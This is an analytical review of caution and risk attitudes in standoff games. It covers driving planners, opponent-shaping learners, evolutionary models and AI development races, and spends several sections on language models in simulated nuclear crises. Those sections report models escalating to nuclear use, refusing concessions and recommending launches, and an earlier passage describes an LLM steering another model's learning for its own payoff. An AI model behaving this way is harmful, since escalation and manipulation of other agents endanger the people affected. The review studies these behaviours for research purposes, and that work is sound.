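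The altruistic planner did worst on total risk. It put its own car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. An objective that ignores the agent's own losses can therefore fail for the same reason as one that ignores everyone else's, since both omit part of the total loss.

These results support the theoretical case for counting joint harm. However, the collective planner's advantage is in estimated risk, the quantity the software minimises, and Tolksdorf and colleagues do not report how many crashes each planner had. Both studies also define risk as expected harm, so apart from the worst-harm term in the earlier planner, they vary whose harm counts but not how heavily they weight bad outcomes.

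The other vehicles in both studies also follow fixed paths and never react to the car, so none of them can exploit its consideration for others. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise that a pedestrian who knows an automated car will always stop could step out in front of it at will, just as a challenger could exploit an opponent who always backs down. Their planner can respond by giving less weight to risks to people who cause the danger themselves, though it never ignores those risks completely. They switched this feature off in the tests because traffic that doesn't react can't show whether the feature deters anyone.

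### Learning to stand firm

In theory, a driver can win at Chicken by visibly committing to go first, but if both drivers commit, they will crash. Work on learning algorithms shows that trained agents can discover this tactic without being programmed to use it.

A standard learning agent treats its opponent as fixed when it updates its own policy. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an algorithm called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which expects the opponent to learn too. Let θ_A and θ_B be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V_A be agent A's expected return. LOLA changes θ_A in the direction that most increases

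V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η × B's predicted update)

The look-ahead rate η sets how large an update agent A expects B to make. A can respond to this expected update, and can also change its own behaviour to steer B's update in its favour.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested such agents in Chicken, where each could predict how the other would act. Each agent gets 30 if both yield and -30 if both stand firm. If only one stands firm, it gets 40 and the other gets 0. A risk-neutral player's critical risk is therefore 25%.

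Two standard learners always settled into a pattern where one stood firm and the other yielded, and small differences in their starting points decided which agent did which. They avoided the catastrophe, but the agent that stood firm got everything. An agent that looked further ahead than the other could take the winning role on purpose. In one set of runs, the agent with the higher look-ahead rate learned to stand firm whatever its opponent was going to do, and the opponent learned to yield.

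The table gives the average final payoff of the agent in each row against the agent in each column, when both use LOLA.

| Own look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A developer who wanted to win would choose a rate of 3, which is the best or nearly the best reply to every rate in the table. If every developer did so, their agents would average about 21 each, hardly more than the 20 that standard learners average. Looking further ahead than that makes an agent easy to exploit, so developers have no reason to keep raising the rate.

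The catastrophe occurred when Hutter used Foerster and colleagues' original version of the algorithm, which relies on a linear approximation of the effect of the opponent's update. At high look-ahead rates, both agents ended up standing firm, the worst outcome for each. Each agent predicted that the other was about to yield, which made standing firm look like the better choice, so neither yielded. A standard learner would learn to yield to an opponent who always stands firm. SOS, a rival algorithm designed to prevent such "arrogant" behaviour, failed in the same way.

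In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) likewise found that agents using the approximation crashed at high look-ahead rates, while agents using the exact formula swerved. They also studied a deeper flaw in LOLA, its assumption that the opponent is a standard learner even when the opponent uses LOLA too. Their own method trains a pair of update rules that predict each other correctly, and agents using it swerved. However, they proved that correct mutual prediction doesn't remove arrogant behaviour in every game.

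The agents in both studies maximised expected return, so neither study tests caution directly. In Hutter's game, CVaR at α = 0.1 would lower the critical risk from 25% to 2.5%, which would stop an agent that had some doubt about whether its opponent would yield. It would not stop an agent that was wrongly almost certain that the opponent would yield, because multiplying a doubt by ten makes little difference when the doubt is close to zero. These crashes came from a mistaken model of the opponent, which a risk-averse objective would not correct.

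In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model also learned to influence how another model learned over many repeated games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It guided the other model towards outcomes that maximised the first model's payoff. But in a repeated Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method led to outcomes that were better for both models.

### Loss aversion and a certain crash

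*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) does vary the agents' attitude to risk. Some agents represent AI systems and maximise expected return. Others represent people and follow prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of human choice. They judge each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, give losses 2.25 times the weight of equal gains, and treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

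In their version of Chicken, each player gets 0 if both yield and -10 if both stand firm. If only one stands firm, it gets 1 and the other gets -1. Some of the loss-averse agents know the payoffs and never learn. When two of these meet, they crash in every round.

The decision rule, rather than loss aversion, causes the disasters. For each action it could take, a non-learning agent assumes that the opponent will make its best reply. The opponent's best reply to standing firm is to yield, so the agent expects a payoff of 1 from standing firm and -1 from yielding. It therefore stands firm, and so does its opponent, which reasons in the same way. Each behaves as though it moved first and the other could see its move, although they move at the same time.

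Any agent that prefers 1 to -1 would make the same choice under this rule. Two expected-return agents would crash every time, and so would two CVaR agents at any α, because the rule treats the opponent's reply as certain, so the return has no bad tail for CVaR to weigh. The rule also makes agents fail in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different venues. Each agent chooses its favourite venue, and both get nothing.

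Loss aversion has the opposite effect when an agent accounts for the chance that it is wrong about its opponent. In this version of Chicken, an expected-return player has a critical risk of 10%. With a reference point of 0 and the study's parameters, a loss-averse player has a critical risk of just under 2%, so it yields far more readily, much like a CVaR agent with α slightly below 0.2.

The agents that learned from experience did not repeat the disaster. They learned to yield to a non-learning opponent that always stood firm. When they played each other without memory of earlier rounds, most pairs settled into one agent yielding and the other standing firm.

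Agents that remembered the last two rounds mixed their actions more, and in some pairs each stood firm about 20% or 40% of the time. If their choices had been independent, they would have crashed in 4% or 16% of rounds, but their average rewards show that they crashed much less often. The two players' payoffs sum to -20 in a crash and zero otherwise, so an average of -0.1 each would mean crashes in 1% of rounds. With two of the three kinds of reference point, the learners' rewards settled close to zero. They probably used their shared memory to coordinate, for instance by taking turns.

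Waldner and colleagues find no clear overall advantage for either loss-averse or expected-return learners. The loss-averse learners did better in one-off Chicken with two of the three kinds of reference point, yet the paper's summary describes them as struggling in those games. Prospect theory changed few of the learners' decisions, at most about 1% in the one-off games and somewhat more than 7% in the repeated ones. The study is therefore better evidence about the danger of assuming that an opponent will adapt than about attitudes to risk.

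### Dividing a grid

Schmid and colleagues trained CVaR agents to bargain without words. Two agents move around a grid and claim each cell they step on. At the end of an episode, each agent's payoff is its share of the cells. If either steps on a cell the other has claimed, the negotiation fails, the episode ends and both get -1.

Each agent learns the whole distribution of returns for each move, not just the average, and picks the move with the highest CVaR. The researchers varied both agents' levels of caution and trained each pair for 120,000 episodes. An agent's share fell as it became more cautious and rose as its opponent became more cautious.

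To see why, suppose an agent holds 40% of the grid and could try to claim another cell worth 4%. If the opponent has just taken that cell, the agent's payoff falls from 0.4 to -1. A risk-neutral agent should try if the chance of a clash is below 2.8%, but an agent with α = 0.1 should try only if it is below 0.28%. The cautious agent therefore stops claiming cells near its opponent sooner, and the opponent can take them.

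This agrees with the theory of bargaining for CVaR agents, in which caution doesn't affect their shares when talks can't collapse but weakens their position when any move might end the talks, as it can here. The experiment also includes a danger that the theory leaves out, because learning agents sometimes move at random to explore. A cautious agent may therefore be partly guarding against an opponent's random moves rather than giving in to its demands.

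Schmid and colleagues present the shares as a colour-coded map, without exact figures, and they don't report how often the talks failed at each level of caution. The experiment confirms that cautious bargainers get less, but we can't tell from it whether their caution also prevents breakdowns, as the theory predicts.

Negotiations did fail in a second experiment, but it varied information instead of caution. The seller knows whether a product is good or bad, and the buyer does not. A bad product is worth 0.1 to the seller and 0.3 to the buyer, and a good one is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, so a sale at the right price always benefits both. The agents still made fewer deals when good and bad products were about equally common. A buyer who can't tell them apart may offer only what a bad product is worth, and the owner of a good product will then refuse.

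Caution would probably make this worse. To buy a good product, the buyer has to offer at least 0.4. A risk-neutral buyer should offer that much as long as no more than two thirds of the products are bad, whereas a buyer that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 should do so only if no more than 6.7% are. Caution keeps an agent in the grid away from the move that would end the talks, but in this market the risky move is to accept the deal, so a cautious buyer would turn down sales that benefit both sides.

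## Population models: which attitudes to risk survive competition

A cautious agent that claims less of a grid earns less for the developer who deployed it. If developers and markets keep whatever earns most, cautious agents may disappear even where they prevent disasters. Population models represent this process by treating each attitude to risk as a type. A type's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. Types can spread because customers switch to them, developers copy them or animals inherit them.

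In most of these models, an agent chooses actions according to its objective, but whether its type spreads depends on the return it actually earns. A maximin agent's type therefore spreads or declines mostly according to its average return, even though the agent plans for the worst case.

### Objectives that rivals can see

Suppose each developer chooses a training objective for an agent that will play the overtaking game of Slumbers and colleagues, and each agent recognises its opponent's objective. Maximin agents always stay. Risk-neutral agents always overtake against maximin agents and play their symmetric equilibrium against each other.

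| | Rival chooses maximin | Rival chooses expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Choose maximin | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| Choose expected return | 20, 0 | 3.85, 3.85 |

Although the agents play Chicken, their developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by giving its agent an expected-return objective whatever its rival chooses, yet both would prefer two maximin agents to two risk-neutral ones. If every agent is maximin at first, the road never blocks. The first risk-neutral agents to enter then earn four times as much as the rest, and their type spreads until no maximin agents remain and the road blocks in 5.3% of encounters.

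The population's average return peaks at 7.2, when about 55% of agents are maximin. Selection continues past this point because neutral agents then average 12.8 and maximin agents 2.8.

A worse disaster would not protect the maximin agents. If blocking the road gave each driver -5,000 instead of -50, neutral drivers would overtake only 0.3% of the time, and two neutral drivers would average 4.99. That is still between 0 and 5, so the developers' choice would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

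The dilemma depends on neutral agents failing to coordinate. When Hutter's standard learners played Chicken, one always ended up yielding. If neutral drivers did the same, the road would not be blocked and they would average 10. Agents maximizing expected return would still replace maximin agents, but developers as a group would have no reason to regret it.

### Objectives that rivals can't see

If drivers can't recognise each other, neutral drivers overtake more often, which offsets the caution of maximin drivers just as it offsets that of CVaR drivers.

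| Maximin share of drivers | Neutral drivers overtake | Road blocks | Neutral average | Maximin average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 5.3% | 3.85 | – |
| 50% | 46% | 5.3% | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 75% | 92% | 5.3% | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 90% | 100% | 1.0% | 13.0 | 4.5 |

As long as maximin agents make up no more than 10/13 (77%) of the population, they earn the same as neutral agents, so the shares of the two types can drift without changing how often the road is blocked. Above 77%, neutral agents already overtake every time and can't offset any more caution, so blockages become rarer. But neutral agents then earn more than maximin agents, so their share grows until the maximin share falls back to 77%. Cautious agents can therefore remain a majority without reducing blockages.

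Neutral drivers may take time to adjust to the arrival of maximin drivers. If maximin drivers suddenly replaced half of an all-neutral population and the remaining neutral drivers still overtook 23% of the time, the road would be blocked in only 1.3% of encounters. But overtaking would then earn 11.9 on average and staying only 4.4, so the neutral drivers would soon overtake more. A trial that ended before they adapted would overstate the benefit of caution.

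### Competition that rewards risk-taking

Some contests favour types that seek risk. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) divides a large population into random groups of m members. Each member draws a result from the gamble its type always chooses, and the member with the highest result fills all m of its group's places in the next generation with its own type.

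Suppose one type always gets 1, and another gets 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1. In pairs, the safe type wins two contests out of three and takes over. In groups of five or more, the gambling type takes over. For instance, a lone gambler in a group of five wins a third of the time but fills only a fifth of the places. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups, the type whose gamble has the best upper tail takes over. The lower tail hardly matters, because a catastrophic result counts the same as a narrow defeat.

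The finding that the riskier type prevails is weaker when the whole population competes in a single contest. If two gambles have the same best outcome and are equally likely to produce it, someone nearly always reaches it, and neither type gains a lasting advantage. In a single contest, the proof requires the riskier type's gamble to offer an outcome that no rival's gamble can produce.

*Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (Pulcu, 2017) reports a broader advantage for risk-seeking. In its simulations, 45,000 agents chose between gambles with positive rewards, and the types that collected more reward became more common. With 15 types, a risk-neutral type came to dominate in about 50% of runs and a risk-seeking type in about 48%. With 480 types, the most successful type was as risk-seeking as the simulation allowed.

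However, that type also treated probabilities as smaller than they were. It valued a reward m with probability p at roughly m^1.5 × p^1.33, which ranks gambles in nearly the same order as their expected values. Its advantage may have come from making fewer mistakes. Pulcu's agents choose partly at random, but randomness affects their choices less when the options seem further apart in value, and the exponent of 1.5 widens those gaps. The agents also don't play games against each other, and none of the gambles can ruin them, so the model is weak evidence about standoffs.

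Overconfidence can have much the same effect as a taste for risk. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who each decide whether to claim a prize worth r. A lone claimant takes the prize and loses nothing. If both claim it, each loses c in the conflict and the stronger one takes the prize. Everyone misjudges the rival's strength at random, and some types also overestimate or underestimate their own. When the random errors follow a normal distribution, overconfident types take over if r/c is above about 0.7, because they claim prizes that stronger but hesitant rivals leave. Underconfident types take over if r/c is lower.

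Harmful conflict therefore favours caution in this model. When both sides suffer the full harm, a conflict that does twice as much harm as the prize is worth favours underconfidence. But if the winner suffers only a fifth of the loser's harm, the threshold falls to 0.45, and the same conflict favours overconfidence. Johnson and Fowler model beliefs, not preferences about risk, but their result matters for cautious objectives because CVaR does little to restrain an agent that is nearly certain of winning. A market that favoured overconfident agents could undo much of the effect of training them on CVaR.

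Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, tested whether caution is an advantage across a wide range of situations, using thousands of random games with two players and two actions. Maximin types earned less than types that maximised expected payoff, whichever type they played against, and they died out. Against expected-payoff opponents, maximin types averaged 6.46 and expected-payoff types averaged 6.63, a gap of only about 3%.

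One apparently cautious rule did survive. It minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the payoff of the best reply to the opponent's action. But with only two actions, this rule makes the same choice as maximising expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action, so its survival is not evidence that caution survives.

Risk-taking can also prevent clashes. *The Evolution of Status Preferences in Anti-Coordination Games* (Staab, 2020) studies identical agents who meet in pairs and do well only if one leads and the other follows. Suppose leading earns 3, following earns 1 and choosing the same role earns nothing. Agents who can't tell each other apart must randomise and average 0.75, less than a follower gets. Staab proves that such agents evolve to accept fair gambles over a visible resource such as food, even though the gambles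 lower their fitness. The gambles make some agents richer than others, and the richer agent in each pair then leads. This raises total fitness, whereas a population that refused to gamble would stay equal and keep clashing.

The proof doesn't cover the overtaking game, where both drivers do fairly well if both stay. A visible ranking could still act like the traffic light there, raising the average return of neutral drivers from 3.85 to 10. But the lowest-ranked driver would always give way and get 0, which is less than it would get with no ranking.

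### When losing removes the agent

Selection can favour caution when a loss is final. Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, simulated agents that face one gamble in their lives. An agent gets a payoff of 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise leaves no offspring, so every type averages 1 and a higher χ means more caution. In populations of 100, the average χ evolved to 0.69, compared with the 0.5 expected without selection. The effect faded in populations of several thousand. An approximate formula explains why:

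effective fitness = 1 - (1/χ - 1)/N

In a small population, bad luck can wipe out a risky type before good luck makes up for it. A type that takes a 10% chance of a payoff of 10 has an effective fitness of 0.91 in a population of 100 and 0.9991 in a population of 10,000. Caution also evolved when more than 16,000 agents lived in groups of 128, even with heavy migration between groups. It did not evolve when the gamble made up only a small part of an agent's payoff or when agents repeated it many times.

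This pressure is weak. In a population of 100, staking everything on a coin toss is as bad for an agent as a 1% lower average payoff. By comparison, neutral agents earn several times as much as maximin agents they can recognise. The pressure could matter when objectives are hidden, because neutral and maximin agents then have the same average return. But it would raise the maximin share only to about 77%, and the road is blocked just as often at any share up to that level.

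A stronger effect appears if two agents that overtake at the same time collide and are permanently removed. Suppose objectives are hidden and nearly all drivers are neutral agents, trained with a collision penalty of only 50. A neutral driver gains about 6.5 per encounter but lasts about 19 encounters on average. A maximin driver gains 3.85 per encounter and never collides, so its total gain is higher over any career longer than 22 encounters.

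Maximin wins here because the training penalty of 50 is smaller than the actual loss from a collision. A neutral agent trained on its total career return would count the lost future earnings and overtake less. And if neutral drivers can recognise maximin drivers, they overtake them every time, so the maximin drivers earn nothing however long they last.

The same disaster may also hit every risk-taker at once, for example if they are copies of one program. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, show that a population then grows fastest in the long run if its members differ in their attitudes to risk. In their example, a safe option keeps the number of agents who choose it constant, while a risky one multiplies that number by 4 or by 0.25 with equal probability. In the long run, the population doesn't grow if everyone makes the same choice,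 but it grows by 25% per generation if half choose each option. The fastest-growing mixture ranges from risk-neutral agents to strongly risk-averse ones.

If the bad outcome wiped out all the risk-takers instead of three quarters of them, the same formula implies that the population would grow fastest with one third of agents taking the risk. The cautious agents could then rebuild the population, unless a joint catastrophe destroyed them too.

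### Races between developers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) applies these ideas to competition between AI developers. The experiment paired people in the role of competing companies. In each round, a player could advance one step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. The game lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them equally. But a winner or tied player could lose everything, with a probability that rose with that player's share of unsafe rounds to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

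The table shows a player's expected payoff if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12 | 6.8 |

When the risk is 10%, unsafe development is best whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, these payoffs form a Stag Hunt, in which developing safely is best if the rival does too. A risk-neutral player should develop safely if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will when the risk is 60%, but it needs to be only 3% sure when the risk is 90%.

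The 338 participants in the analysis didn't behave that way. Unsafe choices were about as common at 90% as at 60%, and participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and they tended to choose it when they were behind. These patterns suggest that a rival's behaviour may matter more than a developer's own attitude to risk, but they come from exploratory analysis and need replication.

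Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the race. At a maximum risk of 10%, developers who are always unsafe do best. At 60%, the best strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it is to start safe and then copy. In both the experiment and the model, the risk falls only on the player who takes it, not on rivals or outsiders.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In this model, mergers, ways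 for firms to commit to restraint, and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some conditions.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe, even though standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when uncertainty is extreme. Tan models this as a contest to move first.

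### What would change the pressure

Competition doesn't always make systems less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliability among the things that can change the outcome.

Liability makes neutral agents more careful but doesn't help cautious ones survive. If damages raised each driver's loss from a blocked road to 500, neutral drivers would overtake only 2.9% of the time and block the road in 0.08% of encounters, which would make them almost as careful as CVaR drivers with α = 0.1. But a neutral driver could still take 20 from a maximin driver it recognised, because the road wouldn't be blocked and so nobody would owe damages.

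A shared standard would have to penalise the choice of objective itself. A developer that secretly breaks a maximin standard gains 15 per encounter, so the expected penalty must exceed 15. If inspectors catch half of violations, the fine must exceed 30. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that developers could jointly own an insurance company, police each other through it and set minimum standards for the industry.

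Verification helps if it lets agents be cautious selectively. Suppose an agent stays in lane only when it verifies that the other driver will do the same, and otherwise plays like a neutral agent. With a perfect test, it earns 5 with its own type and 3.85 with neutral agents, who earn 3.85 with everyone. The selectively cautious type therefore spreads.

With an imperfect test, a neutral agent that passes as cautious gets 20 and leaves the other agent with 0. Selective caution can then resist neutral newcomers only if fewer than 1 in 14 of them pass. To spread, it must already make up about 36% of the population if 5% of neutral agents pass, or about 4% if 1% pass. A temporary subsidy or an agreement among a few large developers might bring it to that share.

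However, the error rate may not stay low. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) gives players a fixed probability of seeing each other's preferences, but *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) lets the abilities to detect and misrepresent preferences evolve together. Developers under competitive pressure would similarly have a reason to learn to pass the test.

Repeated play lets developers punish exploitation. Suppose two developers use maximin agents, but if one switches to maximizing expected return, the other permanently does the same. The first to switch gains 15 once and then loses 1.15 in every later encounter. Neither developer gains by switching first if the chance of another encounter is always at least 13/14, or about 93%. A public reputation makes this condition easier to meet, because a developer that exploits one rival faces punishment from all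 its rivals.

Agents that meet repeatedly can also take turns overtaking, which earns each an average of 10. As with the traffic light, neither driver gains by ignoring whose turn it is, so the arrangement doesn't depend on punishment. Maximin agents can't use it because they never overtake.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares selfish learning with an alternative rule. A selfish learner changes its strategy only if the change raises its own payoff. A learner using the alternative rule tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two payoffs are close, and to narrow the gap when they aren't. In repeated Chicken, two selfish learners often ended up with one always yielding. When one of them used the alternative rule instead, the pair usually found a fair and efficient pattern, including taking turns when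 that gave the best payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. Selfish learning won when agents switched learning rules about as fast as they adjusted their strategies. When they switched more slowly, the alternative rule repeatedly invaded, and selfish learning was unstable in many of the games. A developer that replaces an objective after a few poor early results may therefore discard one that would have earned more once its agents and their rivals had adapted.

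## Simulations: language models in nuclear crises and negotiations

In population models, the researcher decides what each type of agent maximises. Language models have no stated payoff for a standoff, so researchers have to infer their attitude to risk from their choices. The best-known evidence comes from simulated nuclear crises, which show how the models behave by default but not whether training them to be cautious would change their behaviour.

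### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. All five escalated early, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues write in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

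Payne (2026) built a more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each player assesses the situation, forecasts the other's move, announces a signal and picks an action, which doesn't have to match the signal. Both players act at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that form an escalation ladder. They see descriptions of the actions but not their scores. Complete surrender scores -95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The player with the higher action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. Actions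 at the nuclear level carry a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which moves the action one to three steps up the ladder. The opponent can't tell that it was an accident.

### Threats and use

Accounts of the study disagree about what its most quoted figure, 95%, measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* gives it as the share of games with nuclear use. Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and that in 95% of games at least one action reached 450, which he counts as tactical nuclear use. The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

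The second figure probably overstates nuclear use, because two of the steps above 450 are threats of an all-out strike, at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in any of them, nuclear use occurred in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 850 or more | All-out nuclear war |
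|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about first strikes. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, once after choosing 950 and once after choosing 725. Payne takes this as a sign that GPT-5.2 kept some restraint. But any accident at 950 leads to 1,000, which is all-out war, so choosing 950 carried a 5% to 15% chance of that outcome and was brinkmanship in Schelling's sense, whether or not the model intended it.

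### Deadlines, concessions and deterrence

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had an announced deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
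| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only one of its four games against rivals, but the rival reached it in the other three. In the overtaking game, one driver giving way is enough to keep the road clear. GPT-5.2 held back from escalating but did not concede, so it slowly lost territory and the crisis continued. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game. In one game it was behind on the last turn and justified a nuclear strike by saying that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

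The deadlines may not explain the whole change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. One involved an imminent enemy attack, and another involved the overthrow of the player's government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action they took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence.

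Threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, including signals. For actions of 450 or more, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another, while Payne's summary in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) gives 25%. Only 28 of these actions had a following turn in which the opponent could respond, so the difference between 18% and 14% is one case. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

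These rates measure how often an opponent retreated, which is only part of deterrence. They don't count attacks that a threat prevented. They also lack a baseline, so opponents may have de-escalated just as rarely after conventional attacks.

### What the game rewards

The rules favour escalation because territory decides who wins and deaths carry no penalty. The prompts also encourage it. In the first-strike scenario, both players read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In another scenario, three allies will reconsider their commitments if the player backs down. The leader profiles also specify risk tolerance, moderate for one state and high for the other.

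Payne answers the objection that such material steered the models by pointing out that each model played both states and kept its own style in both roles, and that identical prompts produced very different behaviour. This is a good explanation of why the prompts don't account for the differences between the models, but the prompts could still have made all three escalate more.

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract scenarios like these offer limited insight into real escalation. His own simulations use concrete cases, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and supply the model with doctrine and history. Nuclear use in his simulations usually stays limited and tends to come when a side is about to lose the conventional war. All-out war was also rare in Payne's games and came under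 deadline pressure, so the two studies are closer than Keay's criticism suggests.

The number of games is also small. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, but a model with a true all-out war rate of 19% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of the same result.

A risk-averse objective might not have helped under these rules. Suppose victory counts as 1 and defeat as 0, and a player is about to lose at the deadline. Escalating can't make its worst case worse than defeat, so neither a CVaR agent nor a maximin agent has a reason to hold back. The result changes only if nuclear war counts as worse than defeat. If war counts as -9, and escalating leads to either victory or war, a risk-neutral player escalates when the chance of war is below 10%, while a CVaR player with α = 0.1 escalates only when it is below 1%. The CVaR player would therefore never choose the step at 950, where the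 accident risk alone is at least 5%.

### Other models and other prompts

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise real states in 76 escalation scenarios. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. These rates can't be compared directly with Payne's 95%, which is a share of games rather than of decisions. In Payne's study, somewhere between 4% and 11% of individual choices reached 450. Gemini recommended nuclear use in 1.9% of answers, the highest rate of the eight. Over the 31 decisions in an average game of Payne's, that rate would give about a 45% chance of at least one use if the decisions were independent.

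Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, and the five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about threats to the state's survival and about nuclear options changed this rate by at most 8 percentage points.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language a model is prompted or told to reason in can change how often it recommends a nuclear launch. The models advised a state with nuclear weapons facing an opponent with none. In a scenario where the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to write out its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the prompt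 told it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch at least 93% of the time in every scenario and language.

Nobody can retaliate in this game, so it doesn't test deterrence. Launching guarantees victory and harms only the other state, so an own-tail objective gives no reason to refuse at any α. In one English run, Claude justified the launch by saying it "eliminates all residual risk".

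### Measured risk attitudes

Simpler games show more clearly how cautious the models are by default. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes stories with the structure of classic games, including 379 versions of Chicken. The table gives the share of choices that maximised the two players' total payoff, which means cooperating in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

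| Player | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 31% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 26% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 85% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 70% | 98% |
| Maximin player | yields | defects | defects |

DeepSeek's choices come close to those of a maximin player. GPT-5.2 leans the same way in Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Claude Opus 4.5's choices look more like those of a player who wants both sides to do well. These comparisons are only suggestive, because different motives can produce the same choice. The Chicken column may also overstate how often the models gave way, because in many of those stories the total is just as high when one side stands firm and the other concedes.

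Even so, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash made no concessions in Payne's crises, although both mostly made the socially better choice in a single round of Chicken. A model's behaviour in a one-off dilemma is apparently a poor predictor of how it will act over many turns when it is told to protect its credibility.

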